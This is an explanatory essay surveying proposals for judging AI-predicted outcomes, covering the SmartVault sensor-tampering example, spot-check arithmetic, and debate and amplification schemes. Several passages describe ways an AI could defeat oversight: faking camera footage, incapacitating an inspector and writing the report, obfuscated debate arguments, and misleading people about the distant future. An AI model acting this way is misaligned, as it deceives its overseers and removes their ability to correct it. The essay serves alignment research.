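# How people could judge AI-proposed outcomes too large or unfamiliar to inspect

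## Asking a person to judge a predicted world

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that plans ahead needs a way to tell good outcomes from bad ones. In a board game, the rules provide one, but nobody can write down such a test for most of what people want from the world. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have therefore proposed asking people to judge the outcomes. The system predicts what a course of action would lead to, a person rates that predicted outcome, and the system takes the actions whose predicted outcomes are rated well. The person doesn't need to understand the plan, much as a patient who cannot follow a knee operation can still tell whether the knee works afterwards.

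The person must still understand the outcome, which is much harder when it is the state of a country in fifty years than when it is a robot's path across a room. A whole world is too large to look through, so someone must choose which parts to show, and a distant future may contain technology, beings and ways of life that people today cannot assess. Researchers disagree about how to solve this. Some would have AI systems help people check an outcome piece by piece. Others would ask only whether people stay safe and leave everything else to later judges. Still others would limit how hard the AI searches for outcomes that win approval, or would infer what people value without relying on their verdicts.

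### From ratings to plans

A predictive model is a trained system that takes the present situation, *x*, and a possible sequence of actions, *a*, and predicts the outcome, *f*(*x*, *a*). A person, the evaluator, rates some of these outcomes. Since a planner may compare millions of outcomes and a person can rate perhaps a few thousand, a second model *R*, usually called a reward model, learns to imitate the ratings. Plan search then goes through possible action sequences and picks the one with the highest *R*(*f*(*x*, *a*)). In this basic version, the evaluator may never see the predicted outcome of the chosen sequence, because *R* does the rating during the search.

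Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built a small system of this kind, called ReQueST, and tested it with simulated users. ReQueST composes hypothetical behaviour for the user to rate, rather than waiting for informative cases to turn up. Some of this behaviour is chosen because the reward model scores it very highly. If the user disagrees with such a score, they have found an error that plan search would otherwise exploit. In a two-dimensional navigation task, the ReQueST agent never entered an unsafe state, while agents from competing methods failed 75% of the time. Reddy and colleagues had to keep the hypothetical cases close to what was realistic according to the predictive model, and they warn that the cases can otherwise become incomprehensible to the user.

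*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) later used real people to train an agent to collect apples in a simulated arena with an open edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena, producing about 10 million frames to train the predictive model. Contractors then spent ten hours rating 700 short clips of play generated by the model, drawing a curve that rose as the agent neared an apple and turned negative near the edge. To choose its actions, the agent sampled 128 random action sequences, predicted where each would lead, carried out the first half of the one with the highest predicted reward, and then planned again. It collected two of the three apples on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer instances of unsafe behaviour than a conventional method needed.

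Two details of that experiment matter for larger cases. First, the contractors had rated nearness to an apple, so the best-scoring plan was to walk up to an apple and stay there, and Rahtz and colleagues had to program a separate bonus for eating it. Plan search finds whatever the ratings reward, even if the raters did not intend it. Second, Rahtz and colleagues openly assume that a person can recognise when a predicted sequence contains an unsafe state or is heading towards one, which is easy to accept in an arena with a visible edge.

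### The SmartVault

The best-known case against assuming that a person can always judge a predicted world comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report of the Alignment Research Center. In its example, the owner of a diamond keeps it in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that can combine in complicated ways to stop a thief. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the machinery, so an AI works it. The AI's predictive model takes the camera's footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. A few of the sequences are simple enough for the owner to understand. Many are not, but the owner can still approve them after seeing a diamond on its pedestal in the predicted footage.

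Some of the sequences that the owner cannot follow keep the diamond safe. Another might end with a thief stealing it and leaving a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera. The predicted footage is the same, but the world-state is different. The world-state is a full description of how things are at some time, including what no camera or sensor records. The owner has only the predicted observations, which are what cameras and other sensors would show.

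If the sensors would show the same footage whether the diamond is present or gone, any rating based on that footage must give both outcomes the same score, however carefully the owner watches. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a predictive model as having internal states that correspond to aspects of the world, including some that never reach the camera, such as the wall behind it. To predict footage correctly after someone has tampered with the camera, the model's computation has to take the tampering into account, so the model contains the deciding information that the footage lacks.

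Installing more cameras, perhaps watching one another, would remove some of the ways a bad world-state could pass for a good one, but not all of them. Christiano and colleagues think independent sensors are worth having, but they list several ways footage of happy people could mislead: the data may not come from the camera, the camera may point at a moving picture, the figures may be automata, the people may be real but acting, or tiny computers may control some of their neurons. A second camera in the room would help detect the moving picture but not the actors. The AI's actions can also affect the sensors themselves, as well as any human inspector. A sufficiently capable system could incapacitate the inspector and write the report itself.

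How far this worry applies in practice depends on how capable the planner is. A dozen cameras might be enough against a weak one. Christiano and colleagues concede that sensors could turn out to suffice, but they object that nobody could know this in advance, and that the owner would keep buying more equipment to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. They would prefer to train the model to answer questions about what it has inferred, which works only if training leads it to report those inferences honestly rather than repeat what a person watching the footage would believe.

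### How long an inspection would take

Even if they succeeded, and the evaluator could get a true description of any part of a predicted world-state on request, the evaluator would still have to look through that world-state. This is the search problem, and we can estimate its size with rough arithmetic.

A person who spent one second on each of 8 billion people would need about 254 years, without sleep, to review a single moment of a predicted world. A plan may have effects for a century, and spending one second on each person for each day of that century would take about 9 million years. A million evaluators working round the clock could finish in a little over nine years if they divided the work equally, but each would see no more than a millionth of what they were jointly approving. Plan search compares many plans, and each would need the same review. These figures also leave out animals,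 rivers, laws, machines and everything else that is not a person.

One second is also an optimistic estimate. Rahtz and colleagues' contractors took ten hours to rate 700 clips of play in an arena containing only three apples. The clips totalled less than ten minutes, so rating them took about 60 times as long as the events they showed.

A prediction can be easy to read and still be too large for a person to inspect. *Transparency for Generalizing Alignment from Toy Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a world model built from concepts much like human ones, with separate, inspectable entries for "chair" and "table". It concludes that such a model of the real world would still be too big for a person to comprehend in the time available, and that most single concepts in it might be too big as well.

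Auditors check a sample of invoices and factories test a sample of bolts, rather than inspecting every one. Random spot checks might also help a person judge a predicted century, since most days in the lives of its people would resemble many others.

If a defect is present in a fraction *p* of places, one random check misses it with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* independent checks find it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A 95% chance of finding it requires *n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*) checks, which is close to 3/*p* when *p* is small.

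| Share of person-days with the defect | Checks for a 95% chance of finding it | Time at one second a check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a million people, on one day of a century | about 109 billion | 3,500 years |

Random checks are good at finding common defects, as the top of the table shows. If a plan would leave one person in a hundred hungry on any given day, an evaluator making such checks would very probably learn of it within five minutes, however large the world is. A proposal that used random checks would rule out a large class of terrible futures with little effort.

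An evaluator who finds no defects in 10,000 checks can say with 95% confidence that the share of bad cases is below about 3 in 10,000. Among 8 billion people, there could still be as many as about 2.4 million bad cases.

Random checks also give every place equal weight, although harm is not spread evenly. Christiano and colleagues mention a complicated factory in Tanzania that, for all anyone can tell, might be making tiny drones designed to kill everyone. If it is, even 3 million random checks of people's lives would find nothing wrong until the drones left the factory.

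The formula also assumes that an evaluator who lands on a defect recognises it. If the evaluator recognises it only with probability *d*, the chance of success falls to 1 − (1 − *pd*)^*n*. An evaluator who notices one defect in ten needs ten times as many checks, about 30 million for the one-in-a-million case. If the defect does not show at all, as with the missing diamond, *d* is zero and no number of checks is enough. Plan search tends to lower *d* even without any intent to deceive, because among bad outcomes it favours those whose faults the ratings miss. In the extreme case, an attractive future conceals a catastrophe, which is called a siren world.

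### Knowing where to look, and what one is looking at

An inspector who had reason to suspect factories would visit them instead of sampling people at random. One visit to the right factory replaces millions of random checks, but somebody has to know which factory. The relevance problem is that someone must pick the few facts to show, and picking well requires knowing which facts would change the verdict. A summary of a predicted country in 2080 might give incomes, life expectancy and survey answers about happiness, all excellent and accurate, but omit that elections can no longer remove the government. Learning this would reverse only some evaluators' approval, so whoever writes the summary already needs a good idea of the evaluator's values, which the exercise was supposed to find out. Trial and error wouldn't solve this, because choosing ten facts from only a thousand allows about 2.6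 × 10²³ summaries. Forethought, a research group that writes about the transition to advanced AI, quotes the economist Herbert Simon's remark that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and showing more facts would leave the evaluator less attention for each one.

The unfamiliarity problem is that an evaluator may lack the concepts or experience to judge what a prediction describes, even when the prediction is accurate. *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that the true future will probably be deeply strange, and suggests imagining a journey back a hundred years to describe the daily life and big problems of the present. Radios, cars and refrigerators were still outside the experience of most people in 1925. Before asking one of them whether a company may keep a record of everything its users search for, the traveller would have to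 explain what a search is, how the company earns money from it, and what happens when the records leak. The person could then give an answer, but the traveller's choice of explanations would have strongly influenced it. An evaluator today who looks at the year 2125 depends in the same way on whoever explains it, and the gap in experience may be wider.

### How close existing systems come

Researchers in 2026 were building agents with the same basic structure as the proposal, on a far smaller scale. *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) describes an agent in which one learned component suggests sequences of actions, a second predicts the states that would follow and a third predicts the reward at each step. A fourth component, a value function, estimates all reward beyond the planning horizon as a single number. This is efficient, but it gives a person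 no predicted states to inspect beyond that horizon.

Other agents use a language model as the predictive model. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) cites several earlier systems that simulate the result of an action on a website before choosing it, and adds one that also uses such predictions to propose better plans. *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) applies the idea to software tools. Its agent simulates a series of tool calls, revises its plan based on the results, and only then runs the real calls. These systems predict the next web page or a program's reply, and other software usually judges the predictions.

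Predicting further ahead takes more computation. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based predictive models, notes that deep tree search explores exponentially more futures than a shallow search. With ten options at each step, there are 10 billion possible futures after ten steps. Errors also accumulate, because each predicted step builds on the one before. *A talk on world models*, a university outreach presentation, compares this to replaying a chess game in one's head, where a few moves are sharp and twenty are mostly guesswork. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a hundred steps in a row right only 37% of the time. The usual solution is to carry out a little of the plan, observe the result and plan again, as the apple-collecting agent did, but this doesn't help someone deciding whether to approve an irreversible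 change.

More accurate predictions would not be enough either. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine AI models simulate actions before taking them. In the tasks that involved acting, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were as accurate as possible. Some models used it in fewer than 1% of cases. Across the experiments, the models misused about 15% of the simulated results, and giving them the simulator or requiring them to use it sometimes lowered performance by up to 5%. Qian and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to difficulty deciding when to simulate, interpreting the results and using them in a decision. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and the GPT-5 family was an exception to the general decline in the acting tasks, so newer models may well do better. The experiment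 is weak evidence about people because the judges were machines, but it does show that having a correct prediction is different from being able to use it.

A prediction can raise these difficulties even if it doesn't describe a whole world. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) gives the example of a web agent that imagines the next page before clicking "Purchase", so that it can change course if the page shows an error or an unintended charge. The imagined page is a prediction of what the agent would observe. If it reads "order confirmed" while the shop charges the card twice, a buyer who approves the purchase based on that page is in the same position as the diamond's owner.

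Size becomes a problem almost as early. Suppose an AI system proposes a program of 100,000 lines, one of which does harm. At five seconds a line, reading the whole program takes about 139 hours. Sampling saves little time, because the chance of reaching the harmful line equals the share of the program that the reviewer reads, so a 95% chance requires reading 95,000 lines. Even a reviewer who reads the harmful line may not notice the problem if the line does harm only in combination with another one thousands of lines away.

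## The case for checking outcomes piece by piece with AI help

A reviewer who would need 139 hours to read a program could ask a second AI system to look for the harmful line. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might go. One AI writes the code, and another criticises it, claiming that a particular function returns a wrong value for a particular input. The first AI defends the function by tracing it step by step. The critic disputes one step, where the code calls a library of ready-made functions, and claims that the library behaves differently. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the production system runs a different version of the library. A person can settle the dispute by looking up one version number, without reading the rest of the program.

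Some researchers think people can judge very large predicted outcomes with help from AI, an approach they call scalable oversight. AI systems search through the outcome, and a person checks the small part that determines the verdict. The speaker in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debate between AI systems, hopes that every answer people rely on will ultimately be based on something a person fully understood.

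### Splitting a question into parts

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) call their method iterated amplification. A person breaks a hard question into subquestions, gives each to a copy of an AI system, and combines the answers. The AI then trains on the combined answers and learns to answer such questions by itself. At first it answers at random, so it can't help. Once it has learned to answer simple questions that the person can answer alone, it can help the person with slightly harder ones, which it learns next. The researcher Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a model trained to imitate a person working with such helpers approximates a tree of people two levels deep, and that repeating the training can add more levels.

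Christiano and colleagues give the example of a person choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. Collecting new evidence about how such systems fare in the long run would take ten years. Instead, the person asks separately about usefulness, cost and risks. The cost question splits into construction, maintenance and disruption, and the construction question splits into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. Somebody must still weigh faster journeys against years of building work, for example. The AI is supposed to learn such value judgements from how the person combines the answers.

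The method suits the search problem because the person can look at small parts of the material as needed, and can often split a question without having seen everything it concerns. If every question splits into ten, ten levels of splitting give 10 billion small questions, more than one for each of the 8 billion people in a predicted world. The person at the top reads only ten answers. However, that person will learn of a defect that affects one family only if, at each of the ten rounds of combining answers, someone, or an AI imitating someone, considers it worth passing on.

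Christiano and colleagues assume that a person coordinating several copies of the AI does better than one copy alone. The improvement can be small, since the AI can learn even from a team that does only 10% better. In their experiments, a hand-written program split up five kinds of artificial problem, so the results don't show whether people can split real questions well.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) applies a similar idea to ratings. In recursive reward modelling, people first train an assistant on tasks they can rate unaided. The assistant then helps them rate the work of the next agent, which helps with the one after that. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, mentions an agent trained for traffic planning as a possible helper. A person rating a predicted city could ask it whether ambulances would get through at rush hour.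 Mistakes can pass from one agent to the next, because each is trained on ratings that the previous one helped produce. If the traffic helper ignores night buses, people will overrate cities without them, and the next agent will learn to plan such cities.

Recursive reward modelling also assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues concede that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer may be as hard as finding it. "Is this future acceptable?" is such a question. They argue that evaluation becomes the easier task again if the person also asks for an explanation, since explanations are usually easier to evaluate than to produce.

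### Critique and debate

An explanation may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) therefore considers training a system both to give answers and to point out flaws in them. A critique of a predicted city might list a hospital without a backup generator and a bridge that cannot carry its expected traffic. Checking these two flaws is far quicker than inspecting the whole city. But the critique may be wrong. For example, the hospital might share a generator with the building next door, and the person may need help to discover that too.

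Irving and colleagues propose an extreme version of this, in which two AI systems argue. Both see the question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues regard as a hypothesis to test.

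Suppose an AI proposes a plan for a coastal city of 10 million people. One debater, the proponent, claims that every resident will have safe drinking water throughout 2060. The critic objects that the wells in the harbour district will be salty by then. The proponent answers that a desalination plant will supply the district from 2048. The critic replies that the plant needs electricity, and that the predictive model shows an eleven-day power cut in August 2060. The proponent says the plant's generator can run for fourteen days on a full tank. The critic says the tank will be empty when the power fails. The judge now asks only how much fuel will be in the tank on that date. If it is empty and the proponent cannot name another water supply, the critic wins.

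By the end, the judge knows almost nothing about the city, but can infer something from what the critic left out, because a capable critic who knew of an easier refutation would have used it. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. The best opening move depends on an enormous tree of possible games, but a single game between strong players is evidence about the whole tree. For the same reason, they would say that a debater loses by abandoning one line of argument for another.

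A debate can quickly narrow a huge claim to a part small enough for a person to check. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers in a long range. One debater states the total for the whole range and for each half. An opponent who disputes the total must say which half is wrong, and the debaters keep halving the disputed part until the judge has a single number to check. The same procedure could apply to a claim about how many people a plan would harm. A century with 8 billion people alive contains about 290 trillion person-days, so forty-nine halvings would be enough to reach a single one.

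The theory of computation has a general version of this result. A judge who can carry out only quick checks can settle the problems in a class called NP when shown one answer with its supporting evidence. If two perfectly skilled debaters argue before the same judge, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is a far larger class. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues present the theoretical result as an analogy, since no real debater is perfectly skilled.

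Debate also needs evidence that neither side can fake. Arguing about whether a coin landed heads is useless unless somebody eventually reveals the coin. The judge of the city's water supply needs to know how much fuel is in the tank, but a gauge reading is only a predicted observation. A critic who knows that the gauge is stuck can say so, but the judge must be able to confirm it. Debate could spare people most of the search through a predicted world, but they would still need a way to get true facts out of the predictive model.

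Halving also works for checking a long simulation if each step follows with certainty from the one before. Realistic predictions involve chance, so a dishonest debater could choose a run of mild winters, narrow election results and timely inventions that are each plausible but extremely unlikely to all happen. The opponent could present another plausible future that turns out badly, but a dishonest opponent could do the same to discredit a fair prediction. Irving and colleagues found no general solution.

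### Which facts would change the verdict

Let *F* be all the facts about a predicted outcome and *V*(*F*) the verdict a person would reach after considering all of them. In practice the person sees a small selection, *S*, and reaches the verdict *V*(*S*). The selection is good enough if *V*(*S*) = *V*(*F*). A fact outside *S* is relevant if adding it to *S* would change the verdict.

This states the relevance problem exactly. A perfect selector must already contain, in some form, the person's verdict on the full picture, because anyone could learn that verdict by showing the person *S* and asking. Testing facts one at a time isn't enough, because some matter only in combination. For example, a person may see no harm in a law that lets the mayor postpone elections during an emergency, or in an emergency with no end date, until they learn of both.

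The table lists ten true facts about a predicted city, with the points one evaluator would give each. The evaluator approves if the points add up to more than zero.

| Fact about the city in 2060 | Points |
|---|---|
| People live to 91 on average | +3 |
| Incomes have doubled | +2 |
| The air is clean | +2 |
| Violent crime has halved | +2 |
| The average commute takes twelve minutes | +1 |
| Every child can learn an instrument | +1 |
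| Parks cover a fifth of the city | +1 |
| Police may search any home without a warrant | −4 |
| Residents cannot vote the mayor out | −5 |
| A tenth of the residents may not leave | −5 |

The ten facts add up to −2, so the evaluator would reject the city after seeing them all. A selector can win approval by showing only the long lives, the higher incomes and the clean air, which total +7. Of the 120 ways to choose three facts from the ten, 38 would win approval without any false statements.

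Suppose a second selector, which gains from rejection, adds three facts. It picks the bottom three, the six visible facts add up to −7, and the evaluator reaches the same verdict as with the full list. Each selector only has to predict which facts will move the evaluator in its favor, not which verdict is right, and it can learn that from winning and losing earlier debates. When one selector leaves out a fact that would hurt its case, the other can gain by revealing it. In a small test by Irving and colleagues, two programs with opposite aims revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit, and a judge program was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% for six random pixels, although in the debate it had only two candidate digits to choose between.

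Opposing selectors can still mislead when many modest benefits together outweigh a few striking harms, because each side can show only three facts. Another evaluator might give each of the seven benefits 3 points and subtract 5 for each of the three harms. The full list totals +6, but the three best facts and the three worst total −6, so this evaluator would wrongly reject the city.

Irving and colleagues suggest letting one side summarise all the evidence while the other challenges any part of the summary. The proponent would claim that the full list comes to +6, and the critic would have to say which part of the sum was wrong. They would continue until they disagreed about one fact, and the evaluator would say how many points it deserved. This works when the considerations simply add up, but Irving and colleagues are unsure whether it works in general. The considerations about the mayor's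 emergency law, for example, don't simply add up.

Selectively chosen truths were also a problem in debates between people. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes tests of debate with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. A dishonest debater could make claims that were each correct but misleading together. The honest debater had to challenge one of the claims, even though none was false. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules so that debaters could also argue about which answer the claims together supported. Under this rule, a critic of the city could concede every flattering fact and still argue that the list was no reason to approve it.

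### Flaws that neither side can find

To find a harmed person's day in 49 halvings, a critic must know which half to choose each time. If the critic knows only that a plan harms somebody on some day, every choice is a guess. With a single bad person-day, the chance of finding it is about 1 in 290 trillion, the same as for one random spot check.

Barnes and Christiano found in 2020 that dishonest debaters could often create this situation deliberately. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can tell which few of the argument's many steps are false. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

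They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians can prove is a product of smaller primes, although nobody is known to have found them. A dishonest debater who denies that it has any such factors can pick a number *X* and claim that no factor lies below *X* and that none lies above it. At least one of these claims must be false. An honest debater who could reliably tell which claim is false could also find the factors, which is thought to be beyond any existing computer. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. The misleading physics arguments contained no similar clue.

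They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim *F*. The debater chooses a statement *A* that seems as likely to be true as false, and asserts both *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false, because the second is false exactly when *A* is true. With suitably chosen statements, the debater can defend both claims in the same way, producing four claims of which exactly one is false. After twenty rounds, there are about a million claims and only one is false, so a judge who follows the debate down to a single claim will almost certainly find that it is true.

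Rejecting every long argument would not help, because honest arguments can be long too. Barnes and Christiano's examples of honest arguments had around 30 claims, with less than half of the argument written out. Judges would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. An expert may reach the answer quickly using concepts learned from years of experience, but an argument for a layperson can't rely on them. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a similar gap for AI systems. Reasoning that is short in a form an AI can check may be too long for the AI to produce in a form a person can check.

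Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if random checking would expose its flaws, either because it is short or because it stays correct unless many steps are wrong. They believe many important decisions cannot be justified by such arguments. Amplification has a similar weakness, because a person may split a question into subquestions the AI cannot answer and may be unable to tell from the combined result that this happened.

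This could easily happen with a predicted city. Two AI systems might both correctly predict, from experience with thousands of similar plans, that the city's pension fund will run out of money. But the plan's budget contains 5,000 assumptions about wages, births and interest rates, and each looks reasonable. The critic may be unable to tell the judge which assumption is wrong, even though its warning is correct.

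### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) was an earlier attempt to help the honest side. In its version of debate, the honest debater can always succeed with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. However, the debaters must write out the entire argument in a form that a person could check. They would have to document how and why every piece of a program's code works, or, for a city, describe every pipe, household and budget line that the claim depends on.

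Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, avoids this because the critic no longer has to locate the flaw. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim for closer examination and says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this with smaller and smaller subclaims until a person can check one directly. The prover gains by correctly predicting which way the estimates are wrong, and gains more when the error is larger.

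Suppose the prover claims that all ten districts of the city have safe water. Both AIs know that one district doesn't, but neither knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one district lacks safe water, which implies that the prover's claim is false, and give each district a 90% chance of having safe water. The prover must then find a bad estimate. It will probably pick a district with safe water, where 90% was ten percentage points too low. If it hides the problem again by splitting that district into ten neighbourhoods, the next error will be about one point, so the prover gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

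If every district really has safe water, an honest prover that knows this can keep saying that the estimates are too low. The estimator must eventually either raise them, contradicting what it said before, or face the person's check. The rewards grow each round, so the prover gains more by exposing the estimator than it lost in earlier rounds.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win under two assumptions. The first is that the prover can correctly answer every subquestion it creates when it splits a question. The second is stability, which means that if each subanswer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the answer to the main question has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fairly small number. In their example, two thirds of all studies find a drug effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority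 disappeared, so ρ is 4.

Only the honest prover needs stability. Without it, the estimator can still win on average against a prover that makes false claims, using computation comparable to the prover's. But the procedure will also reject some true claims, because it cannot distinguish those with fragile support from false ones.

This matters a great deal for claims about whole worlds. Suppose a question splits into six parts, each of which splits into six more, for ten levels, giving about 60 million smallest parts. For a majority claim, such as "most districts have safe water" when four out of six do, ρ is again 4, and a useful training signal takes on the order of 4¹⁰, or about a million, debates. For a universal claim, such as "every district has safe water" or "this plan causes no catastrophe anywhere", one wrong answer can overturn the verdict, so ρ rises to 6 and the number of debates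 to about 60 million. The method then saves nothing compared with picking parts at random.

A prover could try to find a sturdier argument for the same conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to a programmer who supplies many tests that together make it likely that the code works, though none is conclusive alone. A prover could more easily defend a plan for a city with three independent water supplies than one with a single pipeline, even if the pipeline would never fail. Searching for plans under such a procedure would tend to favour futures with safety margins, which many people would consider an advantage. It would also reject good futures that depend on long chains of conditions that must all hold.

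The guarantee has other limits. It holds only on average over many questions, so it doesn't protect someone deciding on a single irreversible plan. The proof constructs a good estimator using the true answers, but training would have to find one without them. The work the estimator must do also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from how an earlier preprint defined stability. It still lists systematic errors by human judges as an open problem, along with debaters who hide information in the subclaims.

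### Judges who don't know the subject

Even a debate that reaches the right subclaim helps only if the judge can evaluate that subclaim. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of average workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, could evaluate a new piece of string theory, even if the work were split into many subtasks and the workers could listen to AI debates. String theorists might be in the same position if an AI produced work far beyond their own. Carlsmith says it is an open question how far such methods can go, and he thinks research at the level of the best human experts is substantially easier to evaluate than research far above it.

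Irving and colleagues offer a partial reply. They imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, which ends at a single inference containing words the judge has never seen. If both sides agree that every *glorp* has exactly one *fen*, and that this object is a *glorp*, the judge can conclude that it has exactly one *fen* without knowing what either word means. They expect readers to feel uneasy about relying on this, and leave the question of whether people can do it well to experiments. Evaluating a theory also takes more than following its inferences, because a worker who has checked a hundred of them may still not know whether the theory describes anything real or is worth pursuing.

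How serious Carlsmith's doubt is for predicted futures depends on where the arguments end. A dispute about drinking water can end at a fact about a fuel tank, which anyone can understand, but a dispute about whether the city's residents are free might end at a fact such as "most of them let an assistant choose their friends". People who agree on that fact may still disagree about whether it is bad, and splitting the dispute further would produce more facts about the assistant without settling how to judge them. Splitting can also fail to settle a dispute when the judge lacks the concepts to understand the fact it ends at.

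Carlsmith also points out that people are much better at evaluating work in fields where experiments or formal proofs expose mistakes. He says their record is much weaker in fields such as futurism, philosophy and some political debate, where they have little to rely on except thinking about the question. A city planned for 2060 falls partly into each group, because engineers can test a desalination plant before approving it, but nobody can test how people will live together after thirty years under the plan.

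Carlsmith suggests that when people cannot evaluate an answer directly, they evaluate the process that produced it. They could test AI debaters on questions people can check, then study whether the debaters remain reliable as the questions get harder. For predictions, they could start by having the debaters argue about what a city will look like in a year, then wait to see which one was right. An AI could argue honestly about next year but deliberately mislead people about 2060, so Carlsmith considers detecting such behaviour especially important to this approach.

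## The case for asking only whether people stay safe and leaving the rest to later judges

People approving a plan for a city in 2060 could let its future residents decide whether an AI assistant should choose anyone's friends. They would still have to check that those residents will be alive, healthy and able to change their minds. In the appendices to their report on the SmartVault, Christiano and colleagues propose treating the whole future this way. People today would judge only whether they stay safe and have room to grow wiser, and would leave everything else to their wiser successors.

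The proposal requires a solution to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training an AI to report what it knows about a situation when people cannot check the answer. But the AI would have to tell people much less than if it described the future in full, and people would have much less to understand.

### Questions with plain answers

A narrow question already means something to the person asking it and has an unambiguous answer for anyone who knows the facts. "Is my daughter alive?" and "Did anyone tamper with this camera?" are narrow questions, but "Is this a good society?" is not. Christiano and colleagues accept that important events may happen that people have no way to ask about. When a person can't understand the cause of something, the AI may attribute it to chance.

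They illustrate the idea with a chair. An AI might describe the world as constantly changing physical fields, with no concept of a chair. If nobody has touched the chair and a person asks whether it is the one they sat on a minute ago, the AI should still say yes. If someone has swapped the chair for a lookalike, it would be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it. That answer would also be wrong if someone had replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time. Philosophers could argue about whether the result was the same chair, but the narrow question is only why it looks as it did before.

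Asking about causes also helps people judge a strawberry that an AI has built from scratch. It may be unclear whether this counts as a real strawberry, but a person can ask whether it came from a strawberry plant, whether that plant grew from a seed, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. The manufactured strawberry fails this test, and nobody has to settle which arrangements of atoms are strawberries.

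If predicted footage of the future shows people looking well, the ordinary explanation is that they are living normal lives and the cameras are working. Actors or moving pictures could produce the same footage, but only if someone worked hard to make it look normal. Christiano and colleagues want the AI's answers to distinguish the ordinary explanation from every such deception. The AI doesn't have to explain how the deception works, because people can reject the plan once they know the ordinary explanation is false.

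They think borderline cases can be ignored for a similar reason. If the world is going well, it should be obvious that people are alive and healthy. If a prediction leaves this unclear, something has already gone wrong, and the search for plans can move on to another future.

This rule would reject some futures that deserve approval. For example, doctors in 2070 might replace a third of a patient's failing brain with machinery, at her request, and a person today might not know whether that counts as survival. But nobody today would have to approve the operation. If today's people could pass the decision on, someone living in 2070 who had watched friends recover from it could decide.

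### The delegation chain

"How good are the consequences of this action?" is a broad question, so Christiano and colleagues replace it with a long series of smaller choices. In their example, an AI is deciding whether to lock the door of its user, whom we'll call Maria.

1. The AI considers the possible worlds its actions could lead to. Each contains a Maria of tomorrow, in one case behind a locked door and in another behind an unlocked one.
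2. Maria asks narrow questions about what happened to each of them over the next 24 hours. If one missed a meal and the other ate, she will probably prefer the one who ate. She picks the person whose decisions she would most trust, *H*₁, without working out the long-run consequences. This is usually a version of herself, but she may choose someone else if she is about to die or thinks that person is wiser.
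3. *H*₁ chooses *H*₂ from the same set of possible worlds, again by asking narrow questions. Since *H*₁ lives in the future, the AI has to predict what *H*₁ would say.
4. *H*₂ chooses *H*₃, and the process continues for a long time. Each person has learned a little more than the one before, until the last, *H*-limit, understands enough to have opinions about the far future.
5. The AI predicts how much *H*-limit would like the result of each action open to it now, and takes the action with the highest predicted approval.

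All of this happens before the AI touches the door. Christiano and colleagues expect the AI to use shortcuts instead of simulating every conversation along the way, much as a chess player can see that losing a queen is bad without playing out the game. Maria could also get help with her own choice, for example by having two AI systems debate which successor she should trust and reduce each dispute to a narrow question.

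Christiano and colleagues present the procedure as a rough sketch. Because the future is uncertain, each person chooses a probability distribution over successors, and someone must decide how to combine the successors' differing opinions. Maria might also find later that the AI has no way to get her food that night, and wish it had acted differently a week earlier. The AI should account for that regret when it chooses today's action, which makes the calculation much more complicated.

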